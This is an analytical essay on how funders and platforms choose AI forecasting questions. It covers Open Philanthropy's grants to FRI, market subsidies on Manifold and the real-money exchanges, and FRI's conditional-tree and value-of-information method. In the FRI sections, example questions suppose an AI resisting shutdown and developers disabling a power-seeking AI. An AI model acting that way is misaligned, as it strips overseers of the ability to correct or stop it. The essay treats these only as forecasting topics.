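RAND now offers to help clients design questions and use forecasts from commercial platforms. Officials who accept will depend partly on which questions those platforms choose to list.

### The Forecasting Research Institute and its expert panel

Open Philanthropy's recorded awards to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) total at least $17.8 million, about one and a half times what it has awarded Metaculus.

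| Award to FRI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Science of forecasting, December 2022 | $6,305,675 |
| Analysis of historical forecasts, November 2023 | $60,000 |
| Prize for its existential-risk tournament | $75,000 |
| Study of forecasters who disagree about AI | $150,000 |
| Forecasting benchmark for language models | $100,000 |
| General support, February 2025 (two grants over three years) | $10,080,000 |
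| Panel of AI experts (two years) | $1,071,000 |

The largest award funded research on a specific subject. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists work on how to forecast existential risks, estimates of those risks, and early warning signs. FRI writes its own questions and is independent in how it asks them, but an institute with that brief will ask about extinction more often than one with a grant to study inflation.

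Open Philanthropy says it gave no money specifically for the 2022 tournament, which ran from June to October. But a year earlier it had given Tetlock's team $275,000 to design a possible large tournament on distant and sometimes hard-to-define events, according to its notice *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning*. This may well have been an early plan for the same tournament, though the notice doesn't name it.

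Open Philanthropy awarded the $75,000 prize after the results were out, so it can't have influenced the questions. Open Philanthropy said it wanted challenges to the beliefs behind its AI grants, and the tournament was one, because many participants thought extinction from AI very unlikely. The prize also gave FRI a reason to expect that it wouldn't lose support over unwelcome findings. Of the payments compared here, this one is the most direct evidence that the funder wanted honest answers. It is weaker evidence about the choice of questions, since Open Philanthropy was rewarding a challenge on a subject it already cared about.

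The $1,071,000 grant for an expert panel very probably paid for LEAP, the survey with the "slow" scenario that critics found too fast. Open Philanthropy has described the grant in two notices, with the same amount and two-year term in both. In one, it says the panel will forecast AI capabilities, adoption, economic impacts and other topics. In the other, it says the panel will forecast "the likelihood of potentially harmful AI capabilities and developmental benchmarks".

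It isn't clear which description came first. If the description about harm came first, the project may have broadened as FRI developed it, or the funder may have found a better summary. LEAP's published work fits the broader description, since it covers general progress and when AGI will arrive. Someone who tried to measure the funder's influence from grant notices alone could reach opposite conclusions depending on which notice they found.

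### Manifold and the price of a question

On Manifold, people trade with play money called mana. Any user can create a market on any subject and, in most cases, decide how it resolves. This looks like the best protection against a dominant sponsor, because nobody has to approve a question about AI and discrimination. However, two of Manifold's donors also supported Metaculus. The FTX Future Fund gave Manifold $1.5 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it more than $340,000.

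Users also asked familiar questions. One user copied Metaculus's question on the first general AI system, including the requirement that it assemble a model Ferrari. If people can ask anything and still borrow a well-known milestone, the platform that first defines a milestone also influences the questions asked on other sites.

Manifold also lets people pay to draw attention to a question. A 2024 market page, *Which forecasting projects/organizations will be recommended a grant from Open Philanthropy*, lists a related market on whether Open Philanthropy would accept individual applications for technical AI safety research. That market had a subsidy of 1,500 mana, apparently paid by a user and worth roughly $15 at Manifold's original exchange rate.

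The economist Robin Hanson, whose ideas SciCast drew on, devised a standard way to subsidise a market, and its mathematics shows what a subsidy buys. An automated trader always offers to buy and sell at a price that moves with each trade. The sponsor covers its losses. On a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the most it can lose is:

b × ln 2

Here b is a number that the sponsor sets by deciding how much to put in. A trader who believes the true probability is p, and moves the price from 50% to p, expects to gain:

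b × [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

With a subsidy of $1,000, b is about 1,443. A trader who thinks the event is 80% likely expects to gain about $278 by correcting the price, and so does one who thinks it is 20% likely. The subsidy rewards information in either direction, so it favors neither answer, like the logarithmic score from which Hanson derived the market maker. But a sponsor who puts $1,000 on AI takeover and nothing on AI and wages makes only the first profitable to research. Manifold's formula is somewhat different but rewards traders in the same way.

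### Real-money exchanges

Kalshi and Polymarket let people bet real money on events. Staff decide which contracts to list, though traders can suggest subjects. Kalshi, which American regulators supervise, settles its contracts against sources named in the rules. Polymarket's original exchange sent disputed outcomes to a vote among holders of a crypto token.

Unlike the other payers in this comparison, traders with open positions on an exchange gain from one answer and lose from the other. Open Philanthropy, for example, has no bet on whether AI passes an exam. On an exchange that settles disputes by vote, voters may hold positions too. The exchange earns money when people trade, whatever the answer, so it has little reason to bias a result and a strong reason to list questions people will trade on.

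In 2025 both exchanges ran monthly markets on which company would have the top AI model, settled by a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Nobody needed to commission these markets. They suit an exchange because the companies are famous, the leaderboard is easy to check, and the exchange can offer the same contract every month.

Questions that take years to settle are much harder to sell. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 and costs 10 cents, and a trader thinks the real chance is 5%. She can buy the opposite contract for 90 cents and expect it to be worth 95. Her expected gain is 5.6%, but over 24 years that is only about 0.2% a year. If the contract settled in a month, she would expect to make the whole 5.6% in that month. Kalshi has paid interest on money tied up in positions, which keeps her from earning less than she would in a savings account,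 but an extra 0.2% a year is little reward for the risk.

The price of a question that resolves far in the future can stay wrong for years because correcting it doesn't pay. People who expect extinction have even less reason to trade, because if they're right they won't be alive to collect their winnings or benefit from a good Metaculus score.

A subsidy could make a slow question worth trading. Both exchanges have paid traders to keep offers open in selected markets, mainly to make trading easier. An exchange that pays to improve its busiest markets will widen the gap between popular and neglected subjects, but an outside sponsor who paid for a neglected subject would narrow it.

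The money also attracts skilled forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that people in a recent Metaculus Cup shared $5,000. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth, had made more than that by trading on Kalshi, earning about 6% since June on $100,000. A developer at another company, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. His return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it isn't typical, but people who build good forecasting systems now have a strong reason to use them on whatever questions Kalshi lists.

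### Whether commercial selection is more balanced

Exchanges avoid the concentration of donors that makes Metaculus's question mix suspect. Thousands of traders with different politics and fears determine which questions attract trading, and they need not share Open Philanthropy's view of AI. If balance means that people with a single worldview don't choose the subjects, exchanges are more balanced than Metaculus.

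Exchanges do worse if balance means covering how AI will affect people's lives. Traders favour questions about model releases, leaderboards and company news, which settle in weeks and have a large audience. A contract on a release date also gives an advantage to employees who already know the date. Few traders would bet on a ten-year question about the fairness of automated benefit decisions, even if someone found a source to settle it. Readers who relied on exchanges would see AI mostly as a race between companies, much as readers of RAND's questions would see it as a race between countries.

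This tilt also reaches people who never trade. In December 2025 Kalshi announced partnerships with CNN and CNBC, which brought its prices into television news. Broadcasters can only quote prices for questions that have a market, and heavily traded prices are easier to defend as informative.

In April, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation launched Metaculus's labour hub, with questions on wages, employment by industry and college degrees over two, five and ten years (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2026). A platform that chose questions by trading volume probably wouldn't have asked these. Two weeks after the tournament opened, the sponsors publicised a forecast that American employment would fall 3.4% by 2035.

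Renaissance Philanthropy attributed the fall to AI displacing workers. Total employment can't show that by itself, because a recession or lower immigration could also reduce it. So this sponsor, which was worried about jobs rather than extinction, could also influence how the public understood a forecast, through a press release outside the scoring system. But it got forecasters to work on a subject that critics of the catastrophe agenda had found missing, over periods that would tie up a trader's money for a decade.

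### Whether Metaculus discloses less

Metaculus tells readers more about the source of individual questions than RAND did. It labels its partner questions, though the label is sometimes only a pair of Greek letters. RAND's archive has hundreds of questions, and its 2024 overview names some of the research teams behind them, but a reader of the computing question couldn't tell whether an Air Force planner, a chip researcher or RAND's own staff wanted the answer. Good Judgment's clients can keep both the question and the forecast private, in which case the work has less effect on what the public thinks is important.

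RAND discloses much more about its income than Metaculus does. RAND's *How We're Funded* links to its financial statements and lists funders whose projects came to at least $100,000 in total. Open Philanthropy's first contract with Metaculus would just have met that threshold, but neither of the Long-Term Future Fund's two early grants would have on its own. Metaculus publishes no comparable list, so outsiders have to reconstruct its finances from its donors' announcements.

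RAND also says that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever pays for it. Like the defence that scoring is neutral, this doesn't address who chooses the questions. RAND says elsewhere that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its research topics, so readers can treat its list of questions as a record of what its clients wanted to know.

The exchanges publish their prices and detailed contract rules. They have less to disclose about sponsors because few of their markets have one in the usual sense. Readers can guess why a popular contract exists, but they can't tell which proposals staff turned down or why, and the same is true of Metaculus.

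## Ways of choosing questions that do not rest on one sponsor

A forecasting platform can take its questions from experts, people on opposite sides of an argument, readers of a blog, or a language model, rather than from its sponsor. Each of these makes it harder for a sponsor to control a particular question. But someone still has to pick the experts or choose the text that goes into the model, and a sponsor may influence those choices.

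### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) made the most thorough attempt to find AI questions worth asking. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters using a method called conditional trees.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which FRI defined as a world population below 5,000. The interviewee then named the event that would raise this estimate the most, out of those at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030. The interviewer repeated this for later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The answers form a tree, because each event splits the future into a branch where it happens and one where it doesn't, with a new estimate of the risk on each. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the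 most valuable questions.

The experts didn't have to write resolution criteria. FRI's staff considered several wordings for each idea before choosing one. One expert worried about AI denying many people control over their own lives, for instance by putting them on a blacklist. The staff turned this into a question that resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do one of several things, such as freezing the assets of 1% of the population for a year or keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

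### Measuring what an answer is worth

FRI ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far someone expects an answer to move their forecast of the later outcome, in this case extinction. Let u be the forecaster's present probability of that outcome, r the probability of a yes to the candidate question, and u₁ the probability of the outcome after a yes. The probability after a no follows from these:

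u₀ = (u − r·u₁) / (1 − r)

The formula for the size of a change from u to a new probability x is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(x, u) = x ln(x/u) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − u))

The value of information is the average change, weighted by how likely each answer is:

V = r·D(u₁, u) + (1 − r)·D(u₀, u)

V is also how much the forecaster expects learning the answer to improve their logarithmic score on the later outcome. A forecaster who is nearly certain has little to learn, so FRI divides V by the most that someone with starting belief u could learn, −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u). The result is the share of their uncertainty that the forecaster expects the answer to remove.

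Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10% and considers three invented questions.

| Question | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI resist being shut down? | 20% | 30% | 5% | 13.6% |
| Will an AI disaster kill a million people? | 1% | 80% | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| Will AI replace a tenth of clerical workers? | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.2% |

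For the shutdown question, V is 0.20 × 0.1537 + 0.80 × 0.0167 = 0.0441, and the maximum is 0.325. The disaster would change the forecast far more if it happened, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is worth less than a third as much as asking about the shutdown.

The choice of formula matters. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) showed in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* that Kullback–Leibler divergence, unlike the ordinary distance between two beliefs, corresponds to the value of information to someone making a decision.

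A forecast may be valuable to someone other than the person who asks for it. *Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) works through a choice about whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has a 30% chance, carrying the umbrella costs 5, and getting wet costs 50. Without a forecast, it's best to carry the umbrella every day, at a cost of 5. With a perfect forecast, you carry it only when it will rain, at an average cost of 1.50, so the forecast is worth 3.50. If the umbrella cost nothing to carry, you would always take it and the forecast would be worthless, though by FRI's measure it would still remove all the uncertainty about rain.

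FRI's measure can therefore give a high rank to a question that changes nobody's plans. Lifland complained that the questions Open Philanthropy commissioned had this problem. Ranking questions by their effect on decisions would fix it, but the calculation would then have to include the sponsor's own options.

### What the ranking found

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. FRI used this screening, along with rankings by colleagues who stood in for the experts, to choose questions for a longer survey that allowed about 20 minutes each. For comparison, it took ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, leaving out any directly about extinction.

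The superforecasters rated 13 interview questions in full, and nine of them scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few raters the difference wasn't statistically significant.

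Some of this advantage probably came from discarding weak questions. Most of the interview questions had passed the screening, while the platform questions had been chosen only for their popularity. As a check, FRI kept two randomly chosen questions that had screened badly. One scored below seven of the ten platform questions, and the other scored about as well as the best of them. The screening was also unreliable, since it had rejected the question that scored highest after FRI restored it.

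The ranking also depends on who does the rating. The eight superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average. Eleven more worried experts, who averaged 16.8%, rated some of the same questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting or housing, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Viruses able to cause extinction are feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
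| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Nobody has built a safe AGI by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence (Metaculus) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The last row casts some doubt on the headline result. The experts ranked the Metaculus question third of the 13 they saw between them, but only the superforecasters rated all ten platform questions. If the experts had rated them all too, the platforms' questions might have ranked much higher. But each question had only four to six experts, so one person's opinion could change an average a lot.

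### The outcome at the top of the tree

FRI also sorted by subject 265 AI questions from public platforms, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold. About 19% of the subject labels were for AI harms or alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), compared with 40% for the interview questions. Social, political and economic subjects made up 33% of the labels for the platform questions and 24% for the interview questions. The interview questions therefore tilted further towards catastrophe than the platform questions did.

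This is to be expected from a tree that ends in extinction. Suppose the forecaster in the invented example cared instead about whether American employment will fall by more than 5% before 2040, and thought this 30% likely overall, 50% likely if AI replaces a tenth of clerical workers and 10% likely if it doesn't. The clerical question would then remove 16.7% of the uncertainty, up from 0.2% when the outcome was extinction, and the shutdown question might remove almost none. Both questions and all the earlier forecasts would be unchanged, so whoever chooses the outcome largely determines which questions make the list.

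Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its influence shows elsewhere too. FRI found its first experts through its funders' recommendations and its own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. One of the 75 questions resolves yes if Joe Carlsmith, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on power-seeking AI, is at least 90% confident that a system of the kind he described exists. If he is unavailable, people who were Open Philanthropy researchers in 2022 nominate experts to decide. The sponsor's staff could therefore pick the judges for a question that came from an independent expert.

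The questions are less narrow than the outcome suggests. The question about people losing access to money, votes, housing or jobs ranked first for 2030 with both groups, and it covers harms that critics of the catastrophe agenda care about. But it was ranked as a warning sign of extinction, and its thresholds are so high that most unfair decisions by automated systems wouldn't count.

The simplest remedy is to build several conditional trees, with different people choosing the outcome for each. FRI has published its interview script and a calculator, so a group of labour economists could run the method on wages, though it would take a lot of time. FRI recommends writing only one or two questions per interview, and found experts much more eager to suggest questions than to rate them. In 2024 FRI knew of no public platform that ranked questions this way, though it had discussed the idea with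 Metaculus and posted several of its own best questions on Metaculus and Manifold.

### Writing questions with opponents

FRI's study of the dispute between people worried about AI and sceptics used adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides look together for the questions that divide them. FRI ranks such questions by their value of discrimination, which is how far apart two people are now minus how far apart they should expect to be once they know the answer. The value can be negative, because some answers would drive people further apart.

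It helps to consult both people who are more worried about extinction and people who are less worried, because they favor different questions. Only three of the 13 questions rated for the conditional trees came in the top half for both groups. In both of FRI's projects, the less worried people preferred questions about concrete harms, and the more worried people preferred questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. A sponsor who invited only one group would get a different list, even if everyone invited was honest.

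FRI's method brings together two sides because they disagree about extinction, so it has no place for a trade unionist who thinks the whole argument is a distraction. FRI would need a different dispute to include her. The method also takes a lot of time from busy people. FRI has used it for research, and Metaculus's ordinary review by volunteer moderators doesn't require anything like it.

Having an AI play one of the sides doesn't work yet, though it would be cheaper. Researchers at FRI told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster instructed to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress just gives higher numbers on every AI question, without working out what those views imply.

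### Contests for suggestions

Scott Alexander runs a yearly prediction contest with Metaculus for readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Readers suggested all the questions for 2026, which covered subjects including American politics, AI and culture, according to the blog's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*. The 2027 contest has $10,000 in prizes for forecasters and $3,000 for question writers. Readers have until 30 November 2026 to suggest questions, and Metaculus will select about 35. The ten people who contribute most to the final list will get between $150 and $700 each.

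The prizes come to about $370 a question, compared with roughly $2,000 a question under Open Philanthropy's two AI contracts of 2019 and 2021. Neither figure includes staff time, but a small sponsor could afford an open contest.

Readers of one blog don't represent the public, though. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained of "a large American bias" in the 2026 contest's questions. The blog's readers also overlap with the effective altruists who fund and use Metaculus, so the contest may bring in many new question writers but few new concerns. A similar contest for readers of a nursing magazine would probably do more to change the mix of questions.

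The rules also exclude questions about slow effects, because every answer must be known by the end of 2027. Metaculus makes the final choice. If it published all the suggestions next to the 35 winners, anyone could check whether its staff favoured some subjects.

### Questions written by machines

In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $356,000 for FutureSearch to automate question writing, which Open Philanthropy called a key bottleneck, according to Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation*. FutureSearch was to make the results free to the public.

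Bosse and colleagues describe a system built at the company that writes forecasting questions from "seeds", which can be any text about current or expected events. They used 2,000 news articles and 500 forecasts of companies' revenue. AI agents researched each seed on the web, drafted up to seven questions and added resolution criteria. Other agents rated the drafts and kept only those with the top rating for quality, clarity and ease of resolution. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 remained after the ratings and the removal of duplicates. Outside forecasters accepted about three-quarters of a sample of 149 and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

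Bosse and colleagues sorted the finished questions into twelve subjects, from hurricanes to the war in Gaza, none of which was AI. Although a funder worried about AI paid for this research on writing questions automatically, the questions reflected the news. Generating questions from seeds is a better safeguard than a promise of independence, because anyone can inspect the seeds.

A sponsor could still easily steer automatically generated questions by choosing the seed articles. For example, someone who supplied 2,500 articles about rogue AI would get hundreds of well-formed questions about rogue AI. Bosse and colleagues suggest concentrating future questions on high-impact areas such as biosecurity and AI development, which are also priorities of their funder. Questions drawn from the news also miss what the news doesn't cover. The questions in this study all had to resolve within about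 three months, and the agents struggled to confirm that something obscure had not happened, which is a problem for anyone asking about little-reported harms in a benefits office.

Some commercial systems no longer need the customer to supply a starting point for questions. In the Hürriyet Daily News article *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Mantic said that the most advanced models can formulate their own questions. A founder of its rival Preseen said that hedge funds are the quickest to buy. The systems will therefore probably get most practice on questions that interest investors.

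### Autocast

Autocast, the automated forecaster that Metaculus introduced in 2026, answers any question a user enters. Hanania asked it about a war between the United States and China and about an AI catastrophe. Letting users choose questions this way changes the public agenda less than a tournament does, because a forecast made for one user doesn't put the subject in front of thousands of others. A sponsor could also try twenty wordings in an afternoon and publish only the one with the most alarming answer, whereas the public site would have some record of the other nineteen.

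AI forecasters have proved themselves mainly on short-term questions. Hindustan Times reported that they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. Astral Codex Ten lists AI progress, long-range forecasts and conditional forecasts as areas where they are still unproven. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a group of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among their failures to foresee AI's progress.

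Developers can test their systems on questions that have already resolved, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that these tests are prone to error because information about the answers can leak in.

AI systems' weakness on conditional forecasts is also an obstacle to cheap conditional trees. Ranking a question requires estimating how likely the later outcome is if the question resolves yes, and FRI found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Cassi, a British startup with the top-ranked AI on Metaculus's leaderboard, is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*. That confidence is Cassi's own assessment, and FRI is preparing a test.

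### Labels, logs, paired wordings and more funders

Simpler safeguards would leave the existing ways of choosing questions alone and make a sponsor's part in them easier to see.

| Safeguard | Already in use | Only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor label | Metaculus's partner accounts, some under pseudonyms | A field on every question for who paid and who proposed it |
| Log of proposals | FRI's list of all its interview questions | A public log of rejected drafts on an open platform |
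| Paired wordings | Surveys by AI Impacts and FRI | A rule that disputed AI milestones open in pairs |
| Several funders | Separate sponsors for some Metaculus tournaments | A shared fund whose donors don't choose the subjects |

Labeling each question with its sponsor would take almost no work. Metaculus's question pages already show authors and dates, as on *When will an ML model achieve 90% of human-crowd performance on Autocast?* (2022), which is about an older AI test that shares the new tool's name. The sponsor could be listed beside the author and date. Grants to the platform itself would need a site-wide notice instead. Some clients might take their questions to a private forum to avoid being named.

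FRI's appendix is an example of a useful log. It prints each expert's rough idea above the finished question, so readers can see what the staff changed. It also marks the ideas that the staff never finished, in one case because the idea was too similar to another. An open platform would have more trouble keeping such a log, since people could flood it with bad drafts and then complain of censorship, and staff would have to spend time explaining their decisions. A log also can't record questions that people never submitted because they expected a refusal. Automated systems have an advantage in keeping logs, since they can save every draft and rating as they go.

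Metaculus's two AGI questions are close to paired wordings, but only by accident. A deliberate pair would open on the same day, and a single headline would show both medians. The drawback is that forecasters would have to answer twice, or the platform would have to split them into two smaller crowds. A sponsor who wanted an early date for AGI could still propose two easy definitions, so the second wording should come from someone who expects a different answer.

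Having more funders helps only if they want different things. One way to count funders, allowing for how much each gives, is to divide 1 by the sum of the squares of their shares of the money. Four equal funders would count as 4. The known philanthropic cash for Metaculus, including Tallinn's recommended grant, comes from the equivalent of about 1.2 equal funders. A sponsor such as Renaissance Philanthropy, which came to Metaculus with questions about jobs, adds more variety than another AI-risk fund giving the same amount. Other groups can also sponsor questions on new subjects if they have the money. A shared fund could help those that don't, provided its donors let a panel they hadn't appointed choose the subjects.
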